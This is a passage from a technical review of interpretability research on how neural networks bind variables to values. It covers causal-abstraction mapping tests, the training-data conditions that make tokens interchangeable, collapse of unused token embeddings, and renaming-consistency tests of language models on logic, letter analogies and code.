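When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the sentences about names, they got scores close to the original ones, about 4 per cent in the feed-forward layer and 70 per cent in the residual stream. The two teams therefore agree about where the signal is, and their disagreement is partly about terminology. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it. Most of the binding experiments described above swapped residual stream vectors or the outputs of whole attention heads, so this objection applies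 less strongly to them than to searches inside feed-forward layers.

### A mapping that does the computing itself

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of a network's vectors. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and a variable might be stored in a way that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping between network and algorithm can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network, provided that five assumptions hold:

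1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
3. From every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps between states that come from actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers perform. The four-line program shows why it is true, using the hypothesis that the network stores P, the variable it has to look up. By the second assumption, the state identifies the whole program, so the mapping can recover the program from the state, run the algorithm on it, and write P into a separate coordinate. If someone swaps that coordinate, the mapping can compute the algorithm's new answer and translate the result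 into a state that makes the remaining layers give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Because the mapping does this computation, the network only has to give each input a different state.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if the weights are real numbers with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large compared with the dimension of the vectors, but they cite evidence that language models can still produce every output in practice.

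The proof doesn't show that such a mapping can be learned from data, so the team tried to learn one, using small reversible neural networks as mappings. They tested hierarchical equality, the task of deciding whether two pairs are of the same kind, matched or unmatched. Rotations worked less well in the third layer than in the first, but this difference disappeared with the more powerful mappings. The most complex mappings scored over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

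The language model experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm chooses between the names using a single variable that records their order. The mappings scored 100 per cent on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage.

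The algorithm that remembers the first object in the hierarchical equality task, however, never got far above 50 per cent on unseen examples. With 1,000 training examples, the mapping could memorise them and score over 99 per cent on them, but with 1.28 million it could not get past 55 per cent even on the training data. So some of the theorem's mappings exist but are too complicated for these networks to learn.

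### Restrictions, new names and controls

The obvious reply is to restrict the mapping. Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows how much this helps. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same result but have different intermediate steps. The team trained one network to store the first formula's steps and another to store the second's. When the mapping was restricted to rotations, the formula each network was trained on scored almost perfectly, while the alternative scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With the more powerful mappings, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both networks.

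Restricting the mappings to rotations needs some justification, however. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do store sequences that way. Sutter and colleagues observed that linear mappings' scores followed Pythia's real performance much more closely than the powerful mappings' scores did. They took this as a hint that storage is linear but admitted that they couldn't turn the intuition into an argument.

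*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can mislead too, by joining causally unrelated features into an imitation of the hypothesised variable. In one task, a mapping more flexible than a rotation let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. In other tasks, rotations were too rigid to find anything meaningful. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

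A second reply is to test the mapping on new inputs, but the result depends heavily on what is new about them. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared no sentences but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the powerful mapping still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly well. Changing the names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, which changing only the sentences had failed to do. This is probably because a mapping can memorise how a random network represents each name, which doesn't help with names that weren't in the training data.

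The third reply is to use controls. A high score means little if the same search also succeeds on a network with random weights, or with an algorithm that the network is known not to use. The original test of distributed alignment search included random networks for this reason. Researchers had a similar debate about how powerful a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues note that it was never settled. They recommend deciding case by case, and reporting the trade-off between a mapping's complexity and its accuracy when there is no good reason to expect linear storage.

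### States the network never produces

In the copying network, every real input gives a vector of the form (x, 0, x), so no input can produce the diagonal swap's (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions commonly create such unnatural states. Suppose a network's natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a vector outside the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the coordinate axes.

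They then measured three popular methods on real models, including a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's tag-swapping experiment. All three changed the answers as intended, but the vectors they produced differed from natural vectors more than natural vectors differ from each other.

This doesn't refute the findings. A change that the later layers ignore is harmless, at least to claims about the network's overall behaviour. But an unnatural vector might activate a hidden pathway that happens to give the predicted answer, or alter behaviour that the test doesn't measure. Whether the vector is harmful therefore depends on the claim. Swapping both sets of Feng and Steinhardt's tags restored the right answers. Vectors that merely disrupted the model would not have done that, but the result doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

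One remedy is to penalize unnatural vectors while learning the mapping. When Grant and colleagues did this for a seven-billion-parameter model, the swapped vectors moved closer to the natural ones, and the intervention remained as accurate as before. On artificial tasks, a version of the penalty also improved the results of interventions on unfamiliar inputs. Grant and colleagues present the method as a first step.

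It's also possible to check afterwards. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, records the mean μ and covariance Σ of each component's normal activations and computes how far a patched activation a is from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}.$$

It flags any patch with D above 2, and treats a flagged patch as suspicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. That threshold would suit a single number but is too low for a long vector, because a typical natural vector in a 500-dimensional normal distribution has a D of about 22. A better standard is the range of distances for natural vectors not used to estimate μ and Σ.

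Swapping a whole vector avoids part of the problem, because the network actually produced the new vector. But the vectors around it come from a different text, so the combination may still be unnatural.

### Hypotheses that fail on harder inputs

Interchange-intervention accuracy describes only the input pairs tested, as *PLOT* (2026) also stresses. For example, the positional account of binding worked for two or three people but not in the middle of long lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that Prakash and colleagues had asked only about the last item in each group, a choice that helped to hide the reflexive pointer.

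The earlier positional account was incomplete rather than wrong, and its failure on long lists led to a better one. Researchers can improve a hypothesis by looking at where it fails on harder inputs.

It is hard to tell from an average score how much a successful intervention proves. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate "(a and b) or c", which it did with 99.7 per cent accuracy. They searched for the final answer at a token position before the one where the model gives its output, and found a direction with an interchange-intervention accuracy of about 0.78. The direction could hold the answer with some noise. To find out, they linked any two inputs for which swaps worked both ways, then looked for groups in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs were linked.

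The largest such group consisted mainly of inputs where "a and b" was false. On those inputs the answer is c, so a direction that tracks only c can be mistaken for one that holds the whole answer. Swaps between these inputs and those where "a and b" was true worked much less often. Li and colleagues then added "a and b" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, found a nearly perfect match for it, and repeated the procedure to find the variable a. They also tried the method on the entity-binding task from Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

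Researchers often choose their next test after seeing the last result, and ordinary estimates of sampling error don't account for this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes evaluations that stay statistically valid under such adaptive testing.

### A checklist for tests of variable binding

None of the binding studies described so far does everything on this list, though most do several of these things.

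1. Write down the algorithm and at least one serious rival, such as "use the first number in the program", and choose inputs for which they predict different answers after a swap. Report the score separately for pairs where the swap should change the answer.
2. Decide in advance what kind of mapping to allow. If a rotation fails and a more flexible mapping succeeds, report both.
3. Run the same search on a network with random weights and with an algorithm that the network does not use. Subtracting chance is not enough, because a flexible search can beat chance on both.
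4. Compare a swap along a few directions with a swap of the whole component. If only the first has an effect, the directions may work through a pathway that is normally inactive.
5. Measure how far the swapped vectors are from natural ones, using held-out natural vectors as the standard.
6. Remove the proposed mechanism as well as swapping it, to find out whether the network needs it.
7. Lengthen the inputs, add more variables, and ask about every position and every kind of item. Break the score down by these features.
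8. Rename the variables in the test inputs, so that the mapping meets names it was not fitted to. New sentences with the old names can leave a memorised mapping undetected.
9. Take the source and the base from texts that share no names, as Wessel did with ABA patterns. If the swap works less well than it does between texts with the same names, part of the signal depends on the tokens.
10. Put familiar tokens in roles they never filled during the network's own training, and then use tokens that the network never trained on at all. A token can be new to the mapping but thoroughly familiar to the network, so item 8 doesn't cover this. Check ordinary accuracy first. If the network can't answer with the new tokens, its mechanism doesn't extend to them, however well the swaps worked on the old ones.

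## Which training data make tokens interchangeable to a network?

A network trained on patterns such as "ga ti ga" can learn a list of the syllables that come first, or it can learn that the third syllable repeats the first. Its training data strongly affect which it learns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Melody Li and Taylor Webb trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and varied the data in four ways. When the data were varied enough, the networks encoded the pattern the same way whatever the tokens were. But Li and Webb tested the networks on the same vocabulary they were trained on, and theoretical work shows that tokens a network has never trained on cause further problems.

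### Role vectors and the flip rate

Li and Webb's prompts each consist of one complete example and the first two tokens of another. After "ga ti ga li na" the right answer is li, and after "ga ti ti li na" it is na. They drew new tokens for every prompt. Their main network uses the GPT-2 Small architecture, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

The third token is the first sign of which pattern a prompt follows. Li and Webb therefore averaged the residual stream at this position over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. These averages are the role vectors. To change the pattern in a new ABA prompt, they subtracted one and added the other:

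$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell} - \bar{h}^{\,\text{ABA}}_{\ell} + \bar{h}^{\,\text{ABB}}_{\ell}.$$

Here h is the vector at the third token and ℓ is the layer. They did this in every layer at once and left the tokens unchanged. If the network encodes the pattern the same way for all tokens, "ga ti ga li na" should now produce na. The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the network gives exactly the answer the other pattern requires.

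A high flip rate shows that one signal for the pattern works across many tokens. A low rate could mean either that the network encodes the pattern differently for each token, or that it doesn't work out the pattern at the third position and instead compares the tokens at the end of the prompt.

### Four ways to vary the data

| What varied | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data |
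|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Vocabulary size | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Role-token bias (share of tokens tied to one role) | Near 0% if all are tied | 98% if none are |

The first result, that networks trained on very few prompts couldn't solve new ones, is the least surprising. The vocabulary had 10,000 tokens, and 200 prompts with four different tokens each can contain at most 800 of them, so nearly every test prompt must have included tokens that the network had never trained on. The network therefore failed what was accidentally a test on unseen tokens, but 200 prompts may have been too few to learn the rule anyway.

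The vocabulary experiment always used two million training prompts, so examples repeated more often when the vocabulary was smaller, which may explain why size mattered. With 50 tokens, there are only 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible complete examples, so each occurs about 400 times in training and the network could memorize which pattern it follows. With 500 tokens there are 499,000, and each occurs about four times. With 10,000 there are almost 200 million, most of which never occur. Memorization of individual examples seems a better explanation for the low flip rates than the solution based on "first-order statistics" that Li and Webb propose, because every token in these data was equally likely to fill either role.

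The effect of adding rules is less clear, because the two rules were ABA and ABB, while the ten were five-token patterns such as ABABA and ABCCC. Some of the increase from 5 to 95 per cent could come from the longer patterns, since those with three different tokens have far more possible examples.

The third and last rows both describe two rules and no bias, but the figure is 5 per cent in the third and 98 per cent in the last, so some other condition must have differed. The higher figure presumably reflects a larger vocabulary or more training.

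### Familiar tokens in reversed roles

In the most biased data, half the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B. Suppose ga and li are always A, and ti and na are always B. Then "ga ti ga" ends in an A syllable and "ga ti ti" in a B syllable, so the network can identify the pattern from the last syllable without comparing it to the others. Networks trained on such data were almost always right on new prompts in which each token kept its role.

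Li and Webb then swapped the two groups. The prompt might now be "ti ga ti na li", and the right answer is na. This tests role reversal, because the networks had never seen ti as A or ga as B. A network that relies on the groups would treat the second ti as a sign of ABB and answer li. Networks trained on fully biased data failed the test with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, but with larger vocabularies, networks passed at every level of bias.

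Symmetry is one way to understand the effect of bias. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) calls a relabelling of the vocabulary admissible if it preserves the relations between tokens that matter for the task. The paper proves that if the data have such symmetries and a transformer's weights start in a certain small family that respects them, gradient descent keeps the weights in that family. It doesn't prove that weights starting elsewhere end up in the family, though its experiments suggest they do. In Li and Webb's unbiased data, any two tokens can change places, but in the fully biased data ga can change places with li and not with ti.

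This would explain why a network treats ga like li, but not why networks with large vocabularies also treated ga like ti, even though nothing in the data favored this. They may have done so because a list of 5,000 tokens for each role is harder to learn than a comparison.

### When the shared signal appears

In the networks with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, long after accuracy had levelled off. Li and Webb compare this to grokking, the delayed generalization that Nanda and colleagues studied. Weight decay can't explain the rise, because Li and Webb used none. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might have had a similar effect.

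A much smaller network, with two layers, two heads per layer and 50 tokens, had a flip rate of 96.2 per cent by the time its accuracy levelled off. The 12-layer network became accurate earlier, but its flip rate was 0 at that point and took about 6.5 times as many steps to catch up. Li and Webb think the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. Another possibility is that a two-layer network has fewer places to work out the pattern, so it is more likely to do so at the third token, where the test can detect it.

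### Pairing entities with attributes

Li and Webb also trained networks on prompts like "Pete jam Ann pie Ann", where the answer is pie. They averaged the network's state at the last token over prompts that asked about the first entity, did the same for the second, and swapped the averages. If the network uses binding IDs of the kind Feng and Steinhardt described, the swap should change its answer to jam. The answer flipped 23 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100 per cent of the time with all larger vocabularies. The test entities were not used to compute the averages, but they had appeared in the network's training data.

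Role-token bias lowered the flip rate here too, from 100 per cent to 44. This is odd, because knowing that Ann is always an entity and pie always an attribute doesn't help the network pair them. The test may explain the drop. If Li and Webb measured flips on prompts with reversed roles, as they did for the patterns, the network would have to answer with a token such as "Ann", which had never been a right answer in training. It might have paired the tokens correctly and failed only to produce the answer.

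### Do networks without attention learn the same thing?

Li and Webb changed one part of the transformer at a time to test whether its design matters. The flip rate was 100 per cent when they gave each position its own feed-forward weights or made queries, keys and values identical. It was about 90 per cent when they used a small network instead of the dot product to compare queries and keys.

Li and Webb then removed attention altogether by training a multilayer perceptron, a stack of ordinary layers that processes the whole input as one long vector. It also reached 100 per cent, in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. With 10,000 tokens, it passed the role-reversal test at every level of bias. It also scored 100 per cent on the pairing task. Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data, not the architecture,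 is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from the flip rate. In the two-rule task, the pattern determines only whether the network should repeat the fourth token or the fifth. A flip therefore shows that the network has a signal that selects one of two options and works for any familiar token, which is much less than a general ability to bind variables. The test is also less specific in the perceptron, which has no separate vector for the third token. Li and Webb had to add the role vectors to its entire internal state, so the result can't show where or how the perceptron encodes the pattern. They acknowledge that the perceptron's mechanism remains unknown.

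Even their transformers reproduced only the first stage of the process that Yang and colleagues found in large language models. Three heads in an early layer marked the third token as a repeat of the first or second, but no later heads predicted a role and fetched its token. Instead, the network kept li and na in separate parts of the final position's vector and rotated the vector so that the correct one reached the output.

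Li and Webb showed the change with a probe, which they trained on ABA prompts to detect whether a particular query token was the answer and then tested on ABB prompts. In the first five layers, the probe picked out the token that filled role A, which is wrong for ABB, but in the last five it picked out the right answer. They suspect that networks need more varied and less predictable rules to develop the other two stages.

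### Templates and new symbols

The theory of new tokens began with a simpler kind of task, in which the network never has to produce a token. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, define a template as a string with wildcards, such as

```
α = 1; β = -1; print(α)   →  label +1
α = 1; β = -1; print(β)   →  label -1
```

Each example is generated by replacing each wildcard with a different variable name. The network predicts the example's label, and the test uses names that never occurred in training.

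They prove that a transformer can learn any set of such templates, as long as no string fits two of them. If x is a test string that fits template z, the network's output f̂(x) and the correct label f(z) satisfy

$$|\hat f(x) - f(z)| \;\le\; C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

with a probability of at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here n is the number of training examples, and C and c are constants that depend on the task. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability with which any one name appears in an example of a given template. If two variables take their names at random from a list of 100, each name appears in 2 per cent of examples, so ρ is 50. More examples with the same 100 names reduce the first term but not the second. Halving the second term takes four times as many names.

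The theorem applies to an extremely wide one-layer transformer in which only the final layer learns. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer transformers, including on ABA and ABB patterns with fixed labels. These models got better at handling new names as the training set grew. But the researchers drew n examples from an alphabet of n tokens, so the amount of data and its diversity increased together. Li and Webb varied amount and diversity separately.

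The reason transformers succeed is easiest to see in the same-different task, where AA has the label +1 and AB has −1. In the simplified network of the theorem, a new string gets a label like those of the training strings it resembles. Attention compares every token in a string with every other, which gives it access to a table of matches:

$$\text{CC}: \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{CD}: \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

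CC has the same table as AA, and CD has the same table as AB, even though C and D are new. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the weights that compare queries with keys gives these matches more influence. This adds one number per head, and in some of the team's experiments it cut the data needed by a factor of ten.

### Can a perceptron compare new symbols?

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that multilayer perceptrons fail on new symbols, however much data they are trained on. Their perceptron has a separate input unit for every token at every position, so CC shares no active unit with AA or AB and resembles both equally. Marcus made essentially the same argument in 1998.

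But Tong and Pehlevan (2024) point out in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* that the proof doesn't cover perceptrons with an embedding table. They trained such a perceptron on the same-different task and tested it on new symbols. It did clearly better than chance once training included about 512 symbols, and it was nearly perfect beyond 4,096. Li and Webb's perceptron also had an embedding table, so their results don't conflict with the proof.

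A perceptron can compare two vectors by subtracting them. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, a later paper by Tong and Pehlevan (2025), gives a solution that needs only four hidden units. If p and q are the sums of the numbers in the two symbols' vectors, the units compute

$$|p+q| - c\,|p-q|,$$

where c is a large positive number, and the network says "same" if the result is above zero. With c = 5, two copies of a symbol with p = q = 0.3 give 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so the answer is "same". Symbols with sums of 0.3 and −0.1 give 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8, so the answer is "different". The difference between two identical vectors is zero whether or not the symbol occurred in training. The method can fail when different symbols happen to have similar sums, which a larger c makes less likely.

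How many different symbols a network needs in order to learn this depends on how it trains, even if its architecture stays the same. Tong and Pehlevan adjusted a scaling factor that controls how much the hidden layer changes during training. When the hidden layer changed a lot, their approximation predicts about 97 per cent accuracy on new symbols after training on only five, whatever the length of the vectors, and simulations matched this prediction. When it hardly changed, the number of training symbols required grew with the square of the vectors' length in the worst case.

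The number of names is also an incomplete measure of diversity. In *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, Guan and Bradic (2026) study what happens when two training examples share a name by chance. The shared name makes the examples look alike regardless of their templates, which can mislead the network. With two variables and 100 possible names, two examples share at least one name about 4 per cent of the time. But in training sets with the same ρ, these overlaps can be spread evenly or concentrated on a few examples, and they can link examples with the same label or with different ones. Guan and Bradic show that the arrangement of overlaps helps determine whether the network still gets new symbols right.

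### Why copying a new symbol is harder

All these results concern fixed labels such as "same" or +1, but completing "wo fe" in an ABA pattern requires the network to output "wo" itself. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that a network can fail to do this even for the simplest template, where the answer is the single input token.

Their network has a single attention layer and uses the same embeddings at the input and the output. If e_x is the embedding of token x, and W combines the attention weights that determine what gets copied, the score for answering y after x is e_xᵀWe_y. Early in training, learning to copy the training tokens adds roughly a multiple η of Σ e_i e_iᵀ to W. The score for copying a new token D then rises by about

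$$\eta \sum_i (e_D \cdot e_i)^2.$$

Random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so each term is close to zero. The network learns to copy A, B and C, but this hardly helps it copy D.

The fix is to replace W with W + bI, where I is the identity matrix and b is one trainable number per head. The score for copying D now includes b‖e_D‖², and training on any token can raise b. Adding such numbers for both comparing and copying gave GPT-2 only 288 extra parameters and slightly improved its predictions of Wikipedia text.

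The theorem covers only the start of training, and it assumes that the embedding dimension grows while the set of training tokens stays fixed. A language model usually has far more tokens than embedding dimensions. Its training tokens could therefore cover almost every direction in embedding space, and copying might carry over to a new token better than the theorem suggests.

### Tokens that training never uses

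New tokens have another problem, which grows during training. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, show that their output weights become more and more alike. If W_i and W_j are the output weights of two tokens that are never right answers, one training step changes the distance between them so that

$$\|W_i' - W_j'\| \;\le\; \bigl(1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p\bigr)\,\|W_i - W_j\|.$$

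η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay, r the maximum length of the network's final internal vector, and p the highest probability that the network gives either token on a training example. As the network learns that neither token is ever right, p falls towards zero and the factor drops below 1. If the factor is 0.9999, 37 per cent of the distance remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1 per cent after 50,000. The proof is for plain gradient descent, but the team observed the same collapse with the optimizer that most language models use. In many models, input and output share one table, so the tokens also become hard to distinguish as inputs.

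Lazić and colleagues tested the consequences with logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?", in which the network had to write out its reasoning. Ordinary transformers failed if even one symbol was new. Transformers with separate attention heads for copying, similar to the repair above, solved problems with one new symbol after training on 9,600 different symbols. When all the symbols were new, they failed no matter how many different symbols they had been trained on.

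Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values, which keeps them distinct, allowed the networks to generalise. Resetting them every 100 steps also worked, given enough diversity or copying heads. When the resets stopped after 10,000 steps, the new tokens' embeddings became similar again, but most networks with copying heads could still tell the tokens apart.

This may explain an earlier finding that seems to contradict Li and Webb's. In *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024), the language model BERT's ability to handle new tokens appeared early in training and then disappeared. Anand and colleagues took versions of BERT saved at different stages of training and replaced the noun and adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy" with random embeddings. They then used a probe to test whether the model distinguished the two by sentence structure. Accuracy rose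 early and had fallen to chance by the end. Li and Webb's small-vocabulary networks developed their shared signal late, but only for tokens they had trained on.

Anand and colleagues also found that periodic resets preserved the ability in small networks trained on an artificial version of the task. These networks learned to use the structure at all only if some words could be both nouns and adjectives. Li and Webb's large-vocabulary networks succeeded without such overlap, but the tasks differ in too many ways to say why only Anand and colleagues' networks needed it.

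Collapse also occurs in released language models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 spare tokens that developers can use for their own purposes. Lazić and colleagues compared the directions of the tokens' embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the smallest model, the spare tokens had an average similarity of 0.78 to one another, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When the team trained the smallest model further on logic problems, the model reached about 90 per cent accuracy in fewer than 500 steps if the symbols were letters or adjectives, but took about 5,000 if they were spare tokens.

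## Do language models answer alike when names are changed?

The training data of released language models includes all the common letters, words and variable names, so these models rarely encounter unseen tokens, which caused Lazić and colleagues' networks to fail. They may still treat one familiar name differently from another. A researcher can test this by giving a model the same problem with several sets of names and comparing the answers. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal states, so it also works on commercial models.

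### Alpha-covariance

Işık and Li measure consistency with a score called alpha-covariance. Let P be the set of renamed versions of one problem. The model answers each version, and the researcher then undoes the renaming in each answer. If the renaming turned a into b, for example, every b in the answer becomes a again. U is the set of distinct answers that remain, and the score is

$$1 - \frac{|U|-1}{|P|-1}.$$

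It is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ.

Suppose the task is to make the formula "a or b or c" true. Three names can label the three propositions in six ways. A model that always replies "a is true" is right every time, but once we undo the renamings, its six replies become "a is true", "b is true" and "c is true", twice each. U has three members, so the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A model that always makes the first-mentioned proposition true would score 1, because it chooses by role rather than by name.

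The score doesn't depend on how often each answer occurs. If a model answers "yes" to 60 of 120 renamed versions of a question and "no" to the other 60, U has only two members and the score is 1 − 1/119, or about 0.99. Alpha-covariance is therefore nearly useless for yes-or-no questions and works best when there are many possible answers.

### Right answers that depend on names

Işık and Li tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, on two tasks. The first was to find truth values that satisfy a formula of propositional logic. The second was to write a sequence of states that satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic, which also describes how things change over time ("a holds until b does"). The table compares GPT-5.2 with small transformers trained only for these tasks.

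| Model and task | Correct answers | Alpha-covariance, 3 propositions | 4 propositions | 5 propositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, propositional logic | 99.73% | 42.97% | 29.87% | 1.03% |
| Small transformer, propositional logic | 95.62% | 95.70% | 93.69% | 76.02% |
| GPT-5.2, temporal logic | 86.83% | 81.76% | 82.97% | 77.56% |
| Small transformer, temporal logic | 98.23% | 96.87% | 95.86% | 91.80% |

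A formula usually has many right answers, so GPT-5.2 could be almost always right and still inconsistent. In propositional logic, nearly all its answers were correct, but only 25.60 per cent were identical to the reference answer. As in the "a or b or c" example, the names can affect which right answer a model gives.

The figure of 1.03 per cent probably makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it is. Five names can label five propositions in 120 ways, so this score means about 119 different answers per formula. But there are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to make five propositions true or false, or 3⁵ = 243 if an answer may leave some out, and many of those won't satisfy the formula. A model could hardly produce 119 different answers by varying the truth values alone. More likely, the score also counts the order in which an answer lists the propositions, since the answers in this task are sequences. A model that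 lists names alphabetically would then seem to give a new answer after every renaming, even if it always chose the same truth values. That violates the equation for renaming invariance, but it isn't an error of logic.

Chance also lowers the score, because a model like GPT-5.2 may answer the same prompt differently when run twice. The result would be easier to interpret if answers were compared without regard to order, and if each unchanged problem were run as many times as the renamed ones to measure how much answers vary without renaming.

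### Scrambled alphabets

Propositions have no meaning beyond the formula, but the letters of the alphabet have an order that every language model has learned. In the analogy "m n o p → m n o q, d e f g → ?", the last letter moves one step along the alphabet, so the answer is d e f h. If the alphabet instead begins x y l k w b f z and, after two more letters, continues j r q a h v g, the same problem becomes "q a h v → q a h g, k w b f → ?", and the answer is k w b z. If each prompt lists its own alphabet, the second problem is a consistent renaming of the first. But a model can solve the first from memory and has to look up the order in the prompt to solve the second.

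In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave letter-string analogy problems to people and to three older models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with unfamiliar ones, especially the symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4 per cent right, GPT-3 48.8, GPT-4 45.2 and GPT-3.5 35.0.

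In a second kind of puzzle, the solver fills in the last cell of a grid of digits. Replacing the digits with symbols lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 81.0 to 79.2 per cent, though the two sets differed slightly because Lewis and Mitchell left out puzzles in which the digits increase, as symbols have no order. Like the ABA patterns, the symbol puzzles depend only on which items are the same. So even these older models could handle new names when they only had to match them. Moving the empty cell away from the corner lowered GPT-4's accuracy much more, to 47.7 per cent.

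Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) had already tested GPT-3 with a scrambled alphabet and with steps of two letters instead of one. Both pairs of critics were examining a claim by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu that GPT-3 could reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' real difficulty was counting, since finding a letter's place in an unfamiliar alphabet means counting along a list. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to find the letters' positions. It did about as well as people, though it got 50 of 120 problems wrong.

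This reply supports the claim that the models can find analogies, but it doesn't show that their answers are unaffected by names, because GPT-4 needed a tool to handle the scrambled alphabet. Trouble with counting may not fully explain the errors either, since the models Lewis and Mitchell tested could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet when asked directly, and many of the one-step problems require only that.

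In late 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet problems to five much newer models:

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
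| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People scored 51.5 per cent on the two-letter problems in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues. Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, but GPT-5.4 was 0.83 points short of a perfect score on the first set and 2.67 points short on the second, so scrambling can't have lowered its scores by more than that. For the weaker models, we can't tell whether the scrambled alphabet or the analogy caused the errors. The problems have also been public since at least 2024, so all five models may have seen them in training.

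Some of the errors may be reasonable answers. Suppose the example turns "x k l y w" into "x y l k w" and the new string is "h r q a j". Sorting by the scrambled alphabet gives "j r q a h", the official answer. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives "h a q r j". Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors followed a valid alternative rule like this, including all ten on two-letter problems that involved repairing a sequence. Three of the 2026 models also did worst on that type, scoring 48, 7 and 3 per cent. Long and colleagues accepted only the official answer.

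### Neutral, shuffled and misleading names in code

A Python program can swap the names of two built-in functions. After `len, print = print, len`, `len` prints and `print` measures length. In *The larger they are, the harder they fail*, Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) reported that language models did not recognise such swaps, and that larger models did worse.

Swapping names is only one way to rename things in code, and the other ways have different effects. Neutral names, such as `func0` and `var1`, remove information. Shuffled names are the program's own names assigned to different things. Misleading names suggest something the program doesn't do.

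Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) give an example of all three. GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that computes the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. The code it received already computed the mean.

- With the original name, `mean_absolute_deviation`, the model finished the function correctly.
- With the neutral name `func0`, it also finished it correctly.
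- With the names of the function and the mean shuffled, it returned the mean, which now had the name `mean_absolute_deviation`.
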